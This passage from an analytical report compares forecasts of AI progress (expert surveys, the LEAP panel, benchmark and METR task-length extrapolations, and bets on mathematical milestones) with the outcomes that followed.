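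Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when asked about tasks, and the question about jobs was the only one of the two that followed a series of questions about particular occupations. The researchers treat this sensitivity to wording as evidence that even the group's combined answer may be inaccurate.

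The organisers average the two wordings because they don't know which gives better forecasts. In every survey, asking about fixed periods has produced later dates than asking for years. All six tasks in the table were achieved earlier than the combined median, so the people who gave years were probably closer on these tasks. A proper test would use the separate medians for all 32 tasks.

Between 15% and 21% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. In 2016, respondents had fewer citations and less experience than a sample of researchers who didn't respond, but neither difference was associated with the date a person gave for human-level machines. In 2023, researchers from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This could especially affect short-term accuracy, since company researchers may have seen results that outsiders haven't. People who had studied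 in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than other respondents. A fully representative survey might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

Grace disputes the criticism that people worried about AI risk dominate the answers. The invitation doesn't mention risk, about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and only about one in ten had taken a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. These are good reasons to think that the survey captures what researchers believe, but they don't show that those beliefs are accurate. Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

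### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel designed to show which experts forecast well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

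Most LEAP questions ask for a measurable quantity on a stated date, often the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040, so the institute can eventually score each panellist. AI Impacts can't do this as easily, because it draws a new sample each time and asks about feasibility. LEAP panellists also wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys.

Those three surveys showed little difference between the four kinds of expert. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups on questions about AI progress, and 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts for 2030.

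Precise questions can still produce misleading results. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. These are different, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also certain that most of the panel won't. The institute corrected its report after critics explained the mistake. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* added that even the slowest scenario may have assumed more progress than many panellists expected, which would have left them with no option that matched their view.

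### The coding question

LEAP's clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score that any AI system would reach. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030. Because the forecasts were for the best score by any system, the 2026 result can't now be lower than 33%.

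One reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to that total. On this view, the rise from 7% to 33% exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

The objection is fair, but it explains only part of the forecasting error. On a test of 15 problems, 14% is about two correct answers. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right only about one time in 20, and a model that could solve 20% would do so about one time in six. Luck may therefore have helped GPT-5.2, especially as it was one of many models that could have set the record. But the panellists were forecasting that record, so they should have allowed for a lucky high score on such a small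 test.

The median expert's forecast for 2026 captured at most 28% of the actual gain from a starting score of one problem in 15, and that share will fall if any model does better by the end of the year. The panel was very divided, at least about later years, and some participants expected much faster progress than the median suggests. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or more by 2030.

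### Later LEAP forecasts

The panel came close to repeating this mistake in the spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected METR task length at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

By then, panellists had raised their expectations of AI's long-term importance. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, about nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by only 0.2 points, from 7.86 to 8.06.

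The superforecasters were also no longer the more cautious group on some questions. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, they expected less AI progress than the experts did. In the spring of 2026, their median date for AI that a majority of the panel would call artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100. Nobody can score these dates yet, but superforecasters may not always expect slower progress than experts.

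### Two forecasts about biology

The institute's research on biological risk produced one large underestimate of AI and one large overestimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would reach various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

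Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

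An error this large over so short a period probably came as much from misjudging existing models as from misjudging future progress. Nearly all the experts came from biology or biosecurity, and they may not have known how close existing models already were. Forecasters can look up the current record on a well-known benchmark, but a new or specialised test may have no recent result. Trend extrapolation would have been little help in that case, because it needs at least two past scores.

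Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a trial of laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three.

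| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five successes in the group without language models and four in the group with them, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But the 95% interval for the group with language models extends only to about 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

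The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest away, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Specialist knowledge didn't produce better forecasts here, whereas the experts had been ahead on AI benchmarks in the persuasion tournament. The virologists' main error was badly underestimating how hard their own field is for beginners. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without language models.

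The two studies suggest that forecasters can underestimate AI's performance on a written test and overestimate its usefulness in practice, even within one subject. However, the trial is only one case, and it used models from mid-2025. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts imply slow improvement from a very low starting point. A trial with current models would show whether the forecasters had overcorrected.

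## Extending benchmark curves and the task-length trend

With a few past scores on a benchmark, a forecaster can predict later ones by formula, usually by fitting a curve to the scores and reading off its value at a later date. This method doesn't rely on the forecaster's impressions of how hard the tasks look, but it still takes judgment to choose the curve and how much history to use.

### From past scores to a forecast

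A straight line works badly for percentages because it eventually passes 100%. Most studies use an S-shaped curve instead, which climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and then flattens toward the top:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here x is the variable the forecaster expects to track progress, such as a model's release date. The parameter a sets the curve's steepness and b its position. To forecast a record, the forecaster keeps only the models that set records, fits a and b to their scores, and puts a future value of x into the formula.

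Along this S-curve, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor each year. If a benchmark score rises from 16% to 40% in a year, the odds rise from 0.19 to 0.67, a factor of 3.5. Another year at that rate brings the odds to 2.33, a score of 70%, and the next two years bring the score to 89% and 97%. A straight line gives 64%, 88% and then an impossible 112% over the same three years. The choice of shape therefore matters most near the ends of the scale.

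Earlier studies predicted benchmark scores from training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. David Owen did this in 2024 for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, also in 2024, replaced compute with a measure of general capability. They used the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which models differ most, which explained about 80% of the variation in scores. The method can't forecast a new model family's scores until someone has tested that family on several benchmarks. It can also predict scores from compute within a known family, but these forecasts tend to be too low because they don't account for better algorithms in later families.

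Pimpale and colleagues used the release date, which developers always publish. The date reflects both growing compute and improving algorithms, though it has no direct effect on a model's ability. Their preferred method uses a straight line to predict the best model's general capability from the date, then an S-curve to convert that capability into a benchmark score. They measured capability with either a combined score like Ruan's or users' ratings on Arena. The second step can draw on every model with a score, not just the few record holders.

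### Tests on later models

Pimpale and colleagues tested such formulas on past data. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each formula to all the earlier groups. They repeated this for six benchmarks. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for record-setting models. This is roughly the size of a typical miss, with extra weight on large ones.

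| Starting from | Directly to the benchmark | Through Arena ratings | Through the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting directly from compute resembles Owen's approach, while using compute to predict the combined score and then forecasting from that score resembles Ruan's. Both methods were off by 10 to 12 points on these data. Predicting a capability measure from the date and then forecasting from that measure was slightly more accurate.

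A second test suggests that the remaining error comes from converting a model's general capability into a benchmark score. When the researchers supplied a later model's actual Arena rating, so that only this conversion could go wrong, the error was still 8.0 points, and with the actual combined score it was 6.8. The comparison is rough because these figures cover all the later models, not just the record holders. Still, it seems that even someone who knew next year's models' general capability exactly would be quite uncertain about their score on any one test.

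The tests are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Some of the periods between fitting and testing were only about two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence for longer ones. They also compared the six formulas only with one another, and not with a forecast of no change, which might have done well too because a record often changes little in two months.

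### The forecasts for January 2026

The paper's forecasts of future scores are a better test. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Arena ratings from the date, then used those ratings to predict scores on three of the benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey. Their forecast horizon was almost the same as the survey's.

The paper makes two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because the score depends heavily on the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a deliberately simple setup, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. For January 2026, the paper predicts 54% with the simple setup and 87% for the best system (55% and 85% in another passage). Leaderboard records can test only the forecast for the best system, since testing the other requires someone to run a 2026 model in the same simple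 setup.

| Benchmark | Formula, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the survey respondents made nearly the same predictions for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified, the formula by about 6 points, and too low on Cybench, the formula by 16. The formula was slightly more accurate than the respondents on both benchmarks. On RE-Bench it was much less accurate than they were, predicting only about a quarter of the year's gain.

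The paper noted that its RE-Bench forecast relied on METR's scores for eight models, and that METR had not tried hard to get the best performance out of them. It also warned that its forecasts might be too low, because nearly all the models behind the curves predated "reasoning" models, which spend extra computation on each answer. The formula's best estimate was that AI would match the expert score of 1 in December 2026, but AI did so about a year earlier. The 95% interval included that date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide a range that including the date is only weak evidence of accuracy.

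Forecasters can avoid fitting a new curve for every test by putting all models and benchmarks on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues described in 2025, does this with item-response theory, a method from school testing. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard test link the two, so the scale can continue after the easy one saturates. The drawback, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is that the resulting number has no everyday meaning.

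Forecasting the index has so far been easier than forecasting single benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166 by the autumn. The trend Cotra extended for her year-end forecast would have reached about 167 or 168 by mid-November. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

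### How METR estimates task length

Unlike Epoch's index, METR's task length has a familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the set METR used in early 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

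AI models then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits an S-curve to the results. This time the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the rate at which the odds of success fall as tasks lengthen. The 50% task length is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals zero. GPT-5, for example, originally had a task length of 25 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. Its odds of success fell from 4:1 to 1:1 over about two and a half doublings of task length, so each doubling cut them by about 43%. On a task of four and a half hours, the same curve gives it a 36% chance of success.

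A 50% chance of success here mostly reflects the mix of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The measure also doesn't show how long an AI system can work by itself, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Because the tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

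### How fast it has doubled

METR's first report, in March 2025, found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. It also noted a possible speed-up since 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the task lengths for 14 models (METR 2026). The table shows how some of the 50% task lengths changed, in minutes.

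| Model | Old task set | New task set | 95% interval, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimated task lengths fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old figures for the earliest models. METR attributes the changes mainly to the choice of tasks, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

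The speed-up seems to extend beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, another coding benchmark, in a setup without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Uncertainty about the human times affects the level of the chart much more than its slope. If every person METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert, every model's task length is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis under various assumptions in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the task lengths by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the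 usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness, which is that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a task length of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's task length was near the bottom of that range, so the rapid growth after it could have been an illusion. But when they estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, it rose along almost the same line as METR's chart. The steady growth therefore seems real, even if some task lengths are misleading.

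### One extrapolation, three answers

If task length starts at L and doubles every d days, then after n days it is

L × 2^(n ÷ d)

Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, held the record for task length at the start of 2026, with 5 hours 20 minutes on the new task set. The end of 2026 is 402 days after its release. Doubling every 196 days would give 2.05 doublings in that time and a task length of 22 hours. Doubling every 131 days would give 3.07 doublings and 45 hours, and doubling every 89 days would give 4.5 doublings and 122 hours. The table applies the same formula to two earlier dates for which there are results.

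| Doubling time | Early February 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 7 hours | 19 hours | 22 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 8 hours | 36 hours | 45 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10 hours | 89 hours | 122 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours | About a work week | Not yet known |

The February result, for Claude Opus 4.6, was above all three extrapolations, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains all of them. Respondents to an online poll held after the model's release, but before METR published a measurement, did no better. They guessed 7.9 hours on average.

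The November result comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks to the task set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length has been doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the middle extrapolation was close, the slowest gave about half the actual figure, and the fastest gave more than double it. The comparison is rough because the starting figure and the result come from different task sets, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

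Press coverage can confuse the comparison further. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the headline figure in March 2025 was seven. A reader who started from four months would see steady growth, when METR's estimate of the doubling time had nearly halved.

### Forecasts that expected more, and one that expected less

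Some forecasters thought even a constant doubling time was too conservative. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months.

The scenario's curve reached about 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, so the curve was too high by a factor of at least 2.7. A plain exponential would have been much more accurate. METR's original paper had already estimated a doubling time of 118 days since 2024, and growth at that rate from o3's 20 minutes in April 2025 gives about 1.5 hours at the end of 2025.

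When GPT-5's result came out in August 2025, one of the forecasters replied that the published curve simplified their model. He argued that the full model's runs that reached superhuman coding by early 2027 did not conflict strongly with GPT-5's result. He may be right, but that makes the model harder to test, because very different growth rates in 2025 could count as consistent with it.

A similar expectation failed in the same month. ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% task length of 8 hours by then. GPT-5's was less than half that on either task set. He calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster, but not dramatically so. Two months after Opus 4.5 came out,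 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Estimates based on a handful of models can change a lot when one or two more are added.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the opposite forecast in early 2026. It put recent growth at about tenfold a year and expected this to slow back to a doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027, once AI companies could no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning. In November there was no sign of a slowdown. The doubling time was 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold growth a year. The forecast could still come true in 2027, but traders on Manifold, whose prices in the spring implied a doubling time of 3.9 months, have been closer so far.

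### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% task length at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low, because METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

Cotra arrived at 24 hours by starting from 5 hours and applying a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20, then adding a little in case growth had become faster. She worked through the faster rates only afterwards. The rate since 2024 from METR's original paper gave 43 hours, and the rate for 2025 alone gave 54. She concluded that she would probably have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone than from the previous seven.

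The November result of a work week, or about 40 hours, supports her first point, since it reaches the top of her central range with six weeks of the year left. It fits her second forecast less well. In March she guessed that, if anyone could measure it, task length would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's. Getting there from 40 hours requires another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current rate. Unless a much stronger model appears in December, her January median was too low by almost half and her March guess was too high by at least as large a factor. The older trend's forecast of 43 hours would have been closer than either.

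### The expert panel's 3.4 hours

LEAP's panellists made a similar forecast in the spring, but for 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told them the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, compared with 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3.0 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. More than four fifths of the gain that the experts expected in eight months had appeared within 18 days of the survey's opening.

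The experts' median implies a doubling every 216 days, almost the same as METR's original seven months. At the faster rate of 131 days per doubling, 1.5 hours would have grown to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The panellists may not have calculated it this way, but their forecast matched the historical trend and left out the speed-up, as Cotra's mostly had.

They may have had a reason to be cautious about 80% success in particular. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* had noticed that the 80% figures were growing more slowly after o3, and suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. Mythos Preview doubled the 80% record, which is evidence against a lasting slowdown.

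The panel's longer forecast was slower still. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even if task length doubled only every seven months from 3.1 hours in May 2026, it would reach eight hours by about the end of January 2027. So the median expert either expected the trend to slow sharply or didn't extrapolate it.

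### Near the limit of the task set

Task length has no upper limit as a measure of AI capability, but METR can measure it only as far as its test tasks allow. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. On 8 May 2026, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose a model is so good that the only informative tasks are ten that take people about 20 hours each, and that its odds of success fall with task length as GPT-5's did. The fitted curve crosses 50% success at 33 hours if the model solves six of the ten, and at 110 hours if it solves eight. Solving two more tasks more than triples the estimate, and both estimates are well beyond the length of any task the model has tried.

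Real task sets have come close to this situation. By Cotra's count, the set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in early 2026 (METR counts 31). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of Cotra's 19 at least once in six attempts, and four every time. Cotra and METR agree that METR had timed people on only five of the long tasks, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. Cotra considers it an advantage that the interval widens as models run out of tasks they fail. On an ordinary benchmark, the interval narrows as scores approach 100%, so the result looks precise just when the test has stopped measuring ability.

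The problem was worse by June. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so a forecast of task length for that month would have had no clear number to be scored against. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR described the model as consistent with a roughly normal advance on the trend.

METR's longer tasks have postponed this problem, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the time people need at the same rate beyond 30 hours as it did below. If difficulty barely rises over some range of these longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in AI could double or triple its measured task length. If difficulty rises steeply, measured task length could stall while models continue to improve.

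Cotra argues that beyond a certain length, longer projects may not be much harder for AI. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually breaks into parts that different people can do at once, and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. The length of tasks AI can do would then grow faster than exponentially, as *AI 2027* had assumed, but this would have as much to do with using task length as the measure as with AI. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

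Even a correct forecast of task length covers only work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment, and models did much worse on these. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below the standard a year earlier. METR does not yet have enough of these tasks to fit a trend that forecasters could extend.

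The gap also appears in companies' own data. Faisal describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% task lengths on real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The estimates from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 11 and 5 hours, both already above the LEAP panel's medians for the end of the year. Both of Naam's real-work estimates were below the 1.5 hours from which the panel started.

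## Forecasts of when mathematical milestones would fall

A mathematical milestone is reached on a particular day, and people often publish forecasts of it for years beforehand, so many forecasts with different horizons can be checked against one date. But forecasters have no series of past results to extrapolate, as they do with a benchmark or METR task length, so they have to rely mostly on how hard the problem looks.

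### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems over two days. A gold medal usually takes five full solutions, though four are sometimes enough. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored at the gold-medal level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold that year.

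Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, had disagreed since November 2021 about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance at about 8%, with a median date of 2039, on a question that counted only open-source systems. Yudkowsky thought this too low and doubled it, though he dropped the open-source condition. Christiano started at 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after looking through ten past contests and finding that a program could miss two problems and still win gold in more years than he had remembered. He set out the terms of their bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned gold under exam conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025.

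The table also shows probabilities for the same achievement from the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament, and early prices from a Manifold market about the bet.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance given |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd (open-source AI only) | November 2021 | 8% |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | 16% |
| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | 40% to 58% |
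| Tournament experts | June to October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2.3% |

The superforecasters answered later than Christiano and Yudkowsky and gave the lowest figure. The Manifold prices look the most accurate, but they are weak evidence of foresight because the market had just opened and a single trader reported moving the price from 58% to 40%.

OpenAI reached gold with a general reasoning model, and said it had not relied on narrow methods built for the task. The people who discussed the bet had mostly imagined a different route. Christiano expected machines to struggle with the hardest problems, so he thought a win would probably need an easy year. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed to 2015, when a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points by brute calculation without solving the one problem that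 needed ingenuity. Christiano was partly right about difficulty. He had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth, and every system that won gold in 2025 failed the sixth.

The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* moved more than twelve years earlier in three years, reaching July 2026 by about October 2024. The middle half of the distribution then ran from March 2025 to October 2028. The median hardly changed after that. In early July 2025, days before the contest, it was 21 June 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), which lists related questions.

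The Metaculus question in the table requires an open-source system, so OpenAI's result didn't resolve it and the crowd can't be said to have missed by eleven months. In November 2025 the crowd's date was still in August 2026. Another Metaculus question asked about a publicly available language model, and its date just before the contest was 10 January 2026, but OpenAI's model was not public either. Christiano and Yudkowsky set no such condition, so their forecasts are not directly comparable with the Metaculus figure in the table. Some of the crowd may also have overlooked the open-source condition, so there is no clean measure of how accurate its early or late forecasts were.

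Programming offers a better test. The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) concerned the International Olympiad in Informatics. The crowd's final forecast was 28 November 2025, almost ten months after the question resolved on 3 February 2025, though only 41 people took part.

### Litt's wager

Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, made his bet in March 2025, four months before the olympiad result. He thought people were exaggerating what AI could do, and told Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that models would probably be doing high-quality research in the next couple of decades, which was later than Besiroglu expected.

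Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI could autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750. Those stakes break even at a 25% chance, so the bet implies that Litt thought the chance was lower, but not how much lower. He wrote at the time that AI was quite likely to be involved in such a paper by 2030 but quite unlikely to produce one by itself.

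Litt was to judge the quality of the papers himself. This avoided a wait for peer review, which can take years at a leading journal, and let him concede whenever he was convinced. He conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet meant to last nearly five years, just after OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems. He said that no AI paper had yet met the standard, but that he expected one very soon.

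He gave two reasons for his error. First, he had assumed that AI would do mathematics in a more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were producing excellent work in what he called a fairly small sliver of the subject. Second, he had noticed in 2025 that the models had far more knowledge than any mathematician but still produced poor research, and he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' strengths made up for them.

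The second mistake is a risk in any milestone forecast. Litt was right about what people need to do good mathematics, but he assumed AI would need the same things. Christiano's idea that a gold medal would depend on an easy year had a similar weakness.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving another.

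| By | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

The experts' first two medians are close to what the historical rate would give. One solution in 25 years implies about a 9% chance of another, with or without AI, by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert therefore expected AI-assisted solutions to arrive at about the pace of past human solutions until 2030, and to accelerate only afterwards.

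In their written reasons, panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A panellist with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

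The two camps also drew different lessons from the olympiad. Optimists thought the gold medals showed rapid growth in mathematical reasoning that would probably continue. Sceptical panellists replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take longer than a mathematician's career. They doubted that language models could invent new concepts, and several thought AI would need a new architecture. The optimists answered that mathematics has the advantage of being checkable, and that language models could work with proof-checking software and human mathematicians.

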